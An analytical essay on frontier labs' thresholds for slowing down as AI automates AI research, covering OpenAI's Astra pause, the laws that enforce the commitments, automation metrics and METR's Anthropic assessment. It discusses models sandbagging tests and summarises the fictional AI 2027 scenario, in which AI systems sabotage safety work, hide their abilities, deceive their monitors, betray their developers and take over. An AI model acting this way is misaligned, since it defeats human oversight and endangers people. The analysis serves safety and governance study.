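OpenAI's framework also calls for a halt if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that promise has already been tested. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outside experts disagreed about whether the company had passed that level. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not qualify, OpenAI had to explain much better how its threshold worked. The article also suggests that a model might have to find a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new strategies against well-defended targets, and both phrases are very open to interpretation.

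On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It described its response eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, the training phase in which a model learns from scores on tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra that met stricter security rules. OpenAI required a new monitoring system to cover all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

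OpenAI confirmed in a post called *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. This was less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level. The threshold had an effect, since the precautions were expensive and delayed work. But OpenAI itself decided which work to stop, how much protection was enough, and when it had met that standard. It could handle a Critical finding in self-improvement the same way.

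OpenAI may change these rules in the next version of the framework. In August, it said only that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. Version 2, from April 2025, is still the published text. The Astra episode strengthens an early criticism of that version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

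OpenAI has since argued that all developers should have the same thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of shared capability levels. OpenAI complains that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

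### An example: a model that doubles the pace of research

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of AI progress at the company that built it, while people still choose the research questions, approve large experiments and decide what to do with the results. The warning time in the earlier example would then shrink from twelve months to six.

If this happened at Anthropic, the model would not meet the test of replacing all research staff, because people would still direct the work. It could meet the other test if Anthropic expected the trend to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic would then have to discuss the finding in a risk report, and get an outside review if the public version left out important facts. Anthropic would have to delay development only if it had clear evidence of a lead over everyone else, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were being careful.

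At OpenAI, the model would almost certainly be at the High level but well short of Critical. A generation of models that took twenty weeks in 2024 would now take ten, while the Critical level requires four. OpenAI would need strong security but would not have to stop development. It may already be past the High level, which requires only the equivalent of one good assistant for each researcher. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its AI agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers, although the value of that work depends on how it is measured.

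Google DeepMind would probably find that the model had reached its acceleration level, since a doubling would almost certainly count as substantial. It would aim for security level 3 and need a safety case before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use. It could keep developing the model in the meantime.

Of the three companies' published thresholds, only Anthropic's could therefore require a stop, and only in the unlikely event that the competitive conditions held. A smaller effect could fall below Anthropic's threshold. If the model doubled the output of the company's researchers, the pace of progress would rise by only about 62%, assuming the λ of 0.7 used earlier. Progress would not have doubled, but the warning time would still have shrunk from twelve months to a little over seven.

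OpenAI's Critical level comes later still. Its speed criterion requires research to run at five times the ordinary pace for several months. At that pace, the twelve-month warning time shrinks to 2.4 months, so it might be over before OpenAI could confirm that the criterion had been met. The other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could trigger a halt sooner, but only if OpenAI recognised such a system before its effect on the pace of research was obvious.

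### A red line based on human approval

Other proposals base the limit on human control instead of speed. At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist.

The model in the example would not cross this line, because people direct its work. But a company could satisfy the rule on paper by having one engineer approve thousands of changes a day that nobody has time to understand. Joshua Clymer and colleagues took up this problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). They noted that it was unclear what counts as meaningful approval, and recommended four minimum safeguards for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate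 AI development:

1. The developer's staff should thoroughly understand the details that matter for safety in how the company trains and tests its systems, even when machines do most of that work.
2. The developer should be able to detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse its compute, for example by starting a training run without permission.
3. The developer should quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
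4. Once rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible, the developer's security should prevent insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software.

These duties would start earlier than most of the companies' own, since significant acceleration would be enough to trigger them, even without a doubling or full automation. None of them explicitly limits the speed of development, but the first could do so in practice, because developers would break it if they built new systems faster than people could understand how each one was made.

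The developers have adopted parts of the list. Anthropic plans to log and search its development work, which serves the first two safeguards. OpenAI concedes that before August it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Its new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is top-priority, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform the authorities if a model that has passed one of the company's critical levels poses a material risk to the public that the company has not dealt with. This stated aim is weaker than the duty to disclose that Clymer and colleagues propose.

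### Which promises the law enforces

GovAI notes that the companies' policies provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks.

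But developers write their own thresholds and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have legally removed its old pause pledge even if the pledge had been in such a framework. The law makes it harder for developers to break a promise quietly, but it does not require them to promise to stop development.

Some of the strongest promises may also be outside the documents the law covers. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU in May 2026. Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but there is no separate tier for self-improvement. The framework applies to internal deployment only in some cases. In announcing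 it, OpenAI (2026) said that internal practices going beyond the law remain in the *Preparedness Framework*. A regulator may have difficulty enforcing the promise to halt at Critical self-improvement because it is in the *Preparedness Framework*.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's closely. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Under a voluntary code of practice, they can meet these duties by adopting and following a safety framework with defined risk tiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not.

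The EU's rules are less clear about internal deployment. The AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. The code calls for developers to consider risks throughout a model's life, but a model that a company never sells and uses only to build its successor may fall outside the Act. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to that use.

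## Measuring how far AI research is automated

All these rules depend on someone noticing in time that AI has taken over enough of the research. Companies already publish how much code AI writes, the length of the tasks it can finish and how much research it leads. But the warning time depends on the pace of the whole research programme, which is much harder to measure.

The companies also have reasons to overstate or understate how much of their research is automated. High figures impress investors, and Anthropic released its June figures, which no outsider had audited, days after filing to go public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. A company that reports low figures can also postpone the duties that apply once it reaches a threshold.

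| Measure | What it counts | How to push it up | How to keep it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI's lines among all the lines a company adds | Let AI write longer programs than necessary | Count every line a person has edited as human |
| Speed-up on a fixed task | How much faster a model makes a given program run | Start with slow code, or train the model on similar tasks | Give the model little time or compute |
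| Length of tasks completed | The human working time of tasks that AI finishes at a given success rate | Quote the 50% success rate instead of 80% | Give the model poor tools |
| Share of research AI leads | Work in which a rater judges that AI took the lead | Add many small projects for AI to lead | Define "leads" narrowly |
| Speed-up factor of the whole programme | Progress with AI compared with progress without it | Choose a slow period as the baseline | Leave out the newest unreleased models |

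### Code and fixed tasks

AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, but that share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project takes ten hours, five for coding and five for choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes half an hour and the whole project takes five and a half hours. The project is then only about 1.8 times faster, even if AI writes every line. Instant coding would only double the speed. If people need as long to check the code as they once needed to write it, the project gets no faster.

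Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply if each line were as useful and concise as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and outsiders cannot check his assumption about the quality of the code.

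A fixed task makes models easier to compare. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make the same piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. That is a large improvement in one skill, but Anthropic's real training code has probably had far more attention from engineers, leaving less to gain. Fixed tasks also become less useful as models improve. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

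The share of code that AI writes and its performance on fixed tasks don't show whether the research is good. Suppose an agent writes flawless code for an experiment comparing two training methods but gives one method twice as much compute. The code would count towards AI's share, but an expert would reject the result.

### Task length and Naam's objection

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time, but only 27-minute tasks 80% of the time. The benchmark is running out of hard tasks, and METR said in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November,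 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help, so the claim is hard to refute. OpenAI has data on real assignments, but it cautioned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as its figures for agent use and research activity.

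A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks the agents can't do.

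In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. For Google's agents, he gets about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can handle grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict.

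Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the relevant code might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times, which is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over.

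Naam's figures are less informative about the speed of research, because they count only what agents finish alone. Suppose a researcher corrects an agent twice and completes a three-day job in an afternoon. Naam's measure would count this as a failure by the agent, even though the work went several times faster. Anthropic staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of assistance. Short real-world horizons are therefore compatible with fast progress, though they are evidence against the idea that AI can already run the research by itself.

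### How much research AI leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz cites this projection as support for short timelines in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but it uses only six months of data to predict the following sixteen.

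A rising share does not necessarily mean that AI is replacing people. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff test many more ideas with AI's help, including some they would once have dropped because the coding took too long. If a team with 100 projects led by people adds 35 minor ones led by Claude, and each project counts equally, Claude leads 26% of the team's work, although people still lead the original 100. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

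OpenAI asked its researchers who had the core ideas behind its latest models. They credited people with all of those behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of the researchers working on the main training phase said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These answers are the recollections of a small group, but they are harder to distort than measures of volume, because running many trivial experiments would not change them.

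### From faster researchers to faster progress

The simplest way to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers is to ask them, but their answers are unreliable. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, in which experienced programmers completed 245 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial is too old to describe current tools, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

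METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers the trial's data unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. The trial also recorded working time poorly for people who ran several agents at once. Randomised trials are the best check on self-reports, but they become harder to run as people come to depend on AI.

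In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey in a February risk report, and for overlooking the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI automates it fully.

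Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how demanding a claim of fourfold productivity is. It would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. OpenAI asked 101 research staff a similar question about what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Taken literally, the team figure means that six people with agents do as much as ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times.

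Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress. If AI has doubled overall progress, she argues, it must have sped up researchers by much more:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, the labour must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
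3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, regards the result as very uncertain. The second step depends heavily on how much weight labour is given. If that weight is 70% instead of 50%, the same acceleration in algorithms would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. Her tenfold figure is close to the results of the Slack polls, but the polls are too weak to confirm it.

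### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study of a company's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data on training methods, compute, staffing and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased models. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could decline requests and redact confidential material from the public version, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

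Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from roughly 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

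The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, and that METR found most of these alternatives about equally consistent with the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws the graph and finds that a single jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits it well. This matters for a slowdown because a one-off jump brings danger closer once, while faster growth keeps shortening the time between later models.

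The baseline is uncertain too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks much of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first reasoning model appeared during METR's baseline period, so the baseline mixes slower and faster growth.

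OpenAI's figures don't show an acceleration like Anthropic's. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. Yet OpenAI's agents did eleven times as much work per researcher in October as in May, according to Infobae. The effect of that extra work may be too recent to move an average that starts in August 2025, and the companies' indices may not be comparable. But Anthropic's doubling is not evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

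The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is considerably better than the evidence that AI is the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains the reasoning: more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. However, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and one of METR's interviewees said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and METR could not publish its main reasons for the 80% estimate.

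METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, while the speed-up factor compares progress with AI to progress without it. Some news reports did not clearly distinguish the two. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be working at 1.2 times its earlier pace. The speed-up factor would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. It would be higher if progress without AI had slowed as ideas became harder to find.

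### Whether Anthropic has passed the "sustained 2x" mark

Anthropic's threshold requires a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the baseline is the fastest pace that the company kept up before AI contributed much to its research. Because the doubling must be sustained, one unusually good model can't trigger the threshold, but it also takes several models to be sure that the threshold has been met.

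Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release) reported no sustained doubling and, according to Mowshowitz, a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

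Much of the disagreement comes from the dates, since the later estimates include stronger models, and some of the rest comes from definitions. The August statement compared research with and without AI, METR's baseline was an average over 19 months, and the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace of an earlier period, which gives a lower ratio if Anthropic once moved faster than METR's average. But even with one agreed definition, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 could not establish whether the company is above or below 2. A rule based on this measure has to specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold.

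### How late outsiders find out

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its August report than in the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

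METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made more than seven months of ordinary progress during those 113 days. It also finished training two more models, one in August or September and another in September or October. A government that relied on public information would have begun its four-month response only when the review came out.

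Some delay would remain even with more openness, because the company itself needs time to recognise a change. If scores rise by 29 points a year instead of 15, a model that appears three months after the acceleration begins scores only about 3.5 points above the old trend. Two versions that dprkay believes are the same underlying model differ by about 1.6 points, so one or two results are not enough to show that the trend has changed.

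Outsiders who see only released models have to wait even longer. Mowshowitz concedes that the public scores could reflect a one-time jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but he says the unreleased models rule this out. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which is when it can begin to affect research.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His argument is a reasonable defense of withholding the methods behind the speed-up, but it does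 not explain why the public should receive a more confident estimate than METR did. A company could publish its estimate and the full range of uncertainty every month without revealing those methods.

### If a model underperforms on purpose

Most of these measures are reliable only if models do their best. A model that could tell when it was being tested, and that expected a high score to lead to restrictions, might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Benchmarks and fixed tasks are the most vulnerable to this, because a model can fail them and still do as much useful work for the company. The capability index is also vulnerable because it combines benchmark results. If Anthropic's newest models had sandbagged, the true acceleration would be greater than 1.9. METR could not test for this itself, because it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

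It is harder for a model to hide its abilities in everyday work than in tests, because hiding its effect on the whole programme would mean slowing the research down, which is what a slowdown is meant to achieve. The model could still underperform selectively, for example by helping with training code but doing badly on tests of independent research. Developers can look for this by comparing its test results with its work for staff. If it regularly solves problems at work that it fails in tests, the difference deserves investigation.

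Naam found the opposite gap, with models doing far better on benchmarks than on OpenAI's real tasks. Models could be deliberately underperforming on the real tasks, but unclear instructions and messy software are a simpler explanation. Anthropic's index has another weakness, because a model concealing how much research it leads could also give its own contribution a low rating. People would have to rate a random sample of the same work to catch this.

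## Slowdown scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

METR's review of Anthropic's models came out almost four months late. Leaders facing a dangerous model may have less time than that to decide what to do, with weaker evidence and a rival close behind. The AI Futures Project has written two detailed scenarios about this decision. In AI 2027, a company may slow down for a few months at the last moment. AI 2040 is a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best people at everything) by ten years.

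### AI 2027 up to the decision

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which led them to a disaster. They then added a second branch, the slowdown, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful ending. The disaster is therefore closer to a forecast than the slowdown is.

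In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses each model to speed up work on the next. The scenario uses a multiplier to track how much this speeds up progress in algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more compute for the other half. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. In March, its successor, Agent-3, takes over all the coding and raises the multiplier to 4, though the overall pace of progress only about doubles.

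By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's progress in algorithms every week. Only a shortage of chips for experiments keeps it from going faster. The company's staff can barely follow the work.

Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company.

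The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Management hesitates because DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government puts its own people on a committee that oversees OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are now happening in weeks. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The committee votes 6–4, and the scenario has two endings, depending on which side wins.

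### The slowdown and the race

In the slowdown branch, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so they have to message each other in English that weaker models can check. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They question isolated copies saved in different weeks about the same past research, and the copies contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had learned to interpret the internals of AI models and hidden this knowledge so that it could give its successor its own aims. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models.

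The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English, whereas Agent-4 did much of its thinking in a form people could not read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but anyone reading its reasoning would notice substantial plotting. This transparency makes it less capable than Agent-4, which had sped up progress in algorithms by a factor of 70. Even during the slowdown, though, Safer-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 20 times faster than people alone could, close to the company's pace in August.

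In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five rival American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, and its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. It still loses its lead, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable, even though OpenBrain has five times as much compute. China wants both countries to slow down, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and the talks produce no agreement.

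Meanwhile, hundreds of researchers use Safer-1 to test new training methods. They train a model, read its reasoning to see what goals it has acquired, and adjust the method. By January 2028 they have produced Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain then speeds up again. Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 in February, against 150 for DeepCent's model, and the president decides to try to beat China rather than make a deal. Safer-4 follows in April and is superintelligent. Some of the alignment researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is so close.

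The deal with China comes in July, when both countries have superintelligent AI. DeepCent's model is misaligned and secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. DeepCent's model and Safer-4 draft a peace treaty under which both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the treaty. China's leaders approve the treaty without knowing about the bargain behind it, and realise only around 2030 that their AI has betrayed them. Most people end up much richer, but a small American committee controls the AI.

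In the race branch, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs and keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people, and the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president refuses. December is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control. That is about three months after the warning signs in September, so the four-month response in the earlier example would come too late. In 2030, an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

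According to the AI Futures Project's summary, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 in the race ending, so the slowdown delays it by only about four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending, and they say in an appendix to the scenario that they don't endorse the slowdown.

### What the good ending depends on

The slowdown ends well because OpenBrain gets a visible warning, its lead over competitors gives it time to slow down, the government is able to act, and OpenBrain finds a working alignment method within months.

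Getting a warning in the scenario depends partly on luck. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, which is better than its monitors at most of what they check. They consider it possible but less likely that the system would copy itself to outside servers before anyone could switch it off, because someone might notice the escape, whereas a system that stays trusted gets to design its successor. The real events of July 2026 are mildly encouraging, since OpenAI's agents gave a very visible warning by hacking other companies, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. But those agents were far less capable than Agent-4, and subtle sabotage of research is much harder to notice than hacking.

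In AI 2027, OpenBrain's two-month lead is too short for its slowdown, because the company takes about three months to get back to its October level of capability. It stays in the race because it takes over its American rivals' compute and because US cyberattacks slow DeepCent, by about 25% in December and 40% in February. A company without that help would have fallen behind, and one with an equally advanced American competitor would have had no lead to use for a slowdown.

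In the slowdown ending, the government closes five companies' projects within weeks, which is possible only because their leaders agree to join OpenBrain instead of suing. AI 2027 acknowledges that without such cooperation, seizing data centres would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Even after the leak, four of the ten committee members vote against slowing down, and changing two votes would lead to the other ending. The people who decide would also lose much of their own power by slowing the research. In reality, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack.

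The most doubtful condition is finding an alignment method that works. In AI 2027, the researchers find one in about three months, helped by many more experts and by models whose reasoning they can read. But if they keep discarding models whose reasoning looks bad, they may end up with one that has learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. AI 2027 warns against training the reasoning to look harmless and predicts that better techniques will exist by 2027. DeepCent faces the same problem in the same months, picks a method that looks good to everyone present, and gets a misaligned superintelligence. AI 2027 has one rushed attempt succeed and the other fail, but these outcomes are invented and are not evidence of which is more likely. By the time of Safer-4, OpenBrain also relies on a safety case written mostly by AI, and would discover a mistake only when it was too late.

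A scenario can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. For illustration, if each of the four conditions independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be about 24%.

### Whether the scenario is too fast

Other critics think AI 2027 moves too quickly from the start. Ramez Naam found that AI agents can complete only short real-world tasks without help, which is one reason to expect slower progress. Another is that researchers need chips to run experiments. The way the scenario was written may also make it too fast, because an author who always picks the most plausible next event leaves out wars, chip shortages and political upheavals, most of which would delay AI.

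In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI takes most of 2027 to go from doing much of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The three-month warning time would become fifteen months at the slow end, long enough for a fairly slow response, and less than three weeks at the fast end.

Some AI 2027 co-authors now expect superintelligence later than 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that his co-author Thomas Larsen's median date was 2030. Kokotajlo expected it sooner.

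The early part of the scenario has held up fairly well. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026. He is judging his own work, but METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough independent check. It implies that AI made the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026. If half of progress comes from algorithms and compute grew at its usual rate, algorithms improved more than twice as fast as they would have without AI. In the scenario, this multiplier was 1.5 in early 2026 and about 2 just before Agent-2 arrived in January 2027, so Anthropic would be slightly ahead of schedule. But the range METR considered plausible for the company's acceleration gives a multiplier of about 1.5 to 3.3, so Anthropic could also be behind. The check doesn't test the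 scenario's most contentious claim, that the multiplier will rise from 3 to 50 in the eight months after Agent-2 arrives.

### AI 2040: a ten-year delay

In July 2026 the same group published a plan for avoiding the choice OpenBrain faced. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its main steps are:

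1. In 2027, Congress passes a law on AI transparency. It is useful, but the race continues.
2. In 2028, AI dominates the presidential election. AI companies are by then so large that they may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military. The candidates debate whether to race China or make a deal with it.
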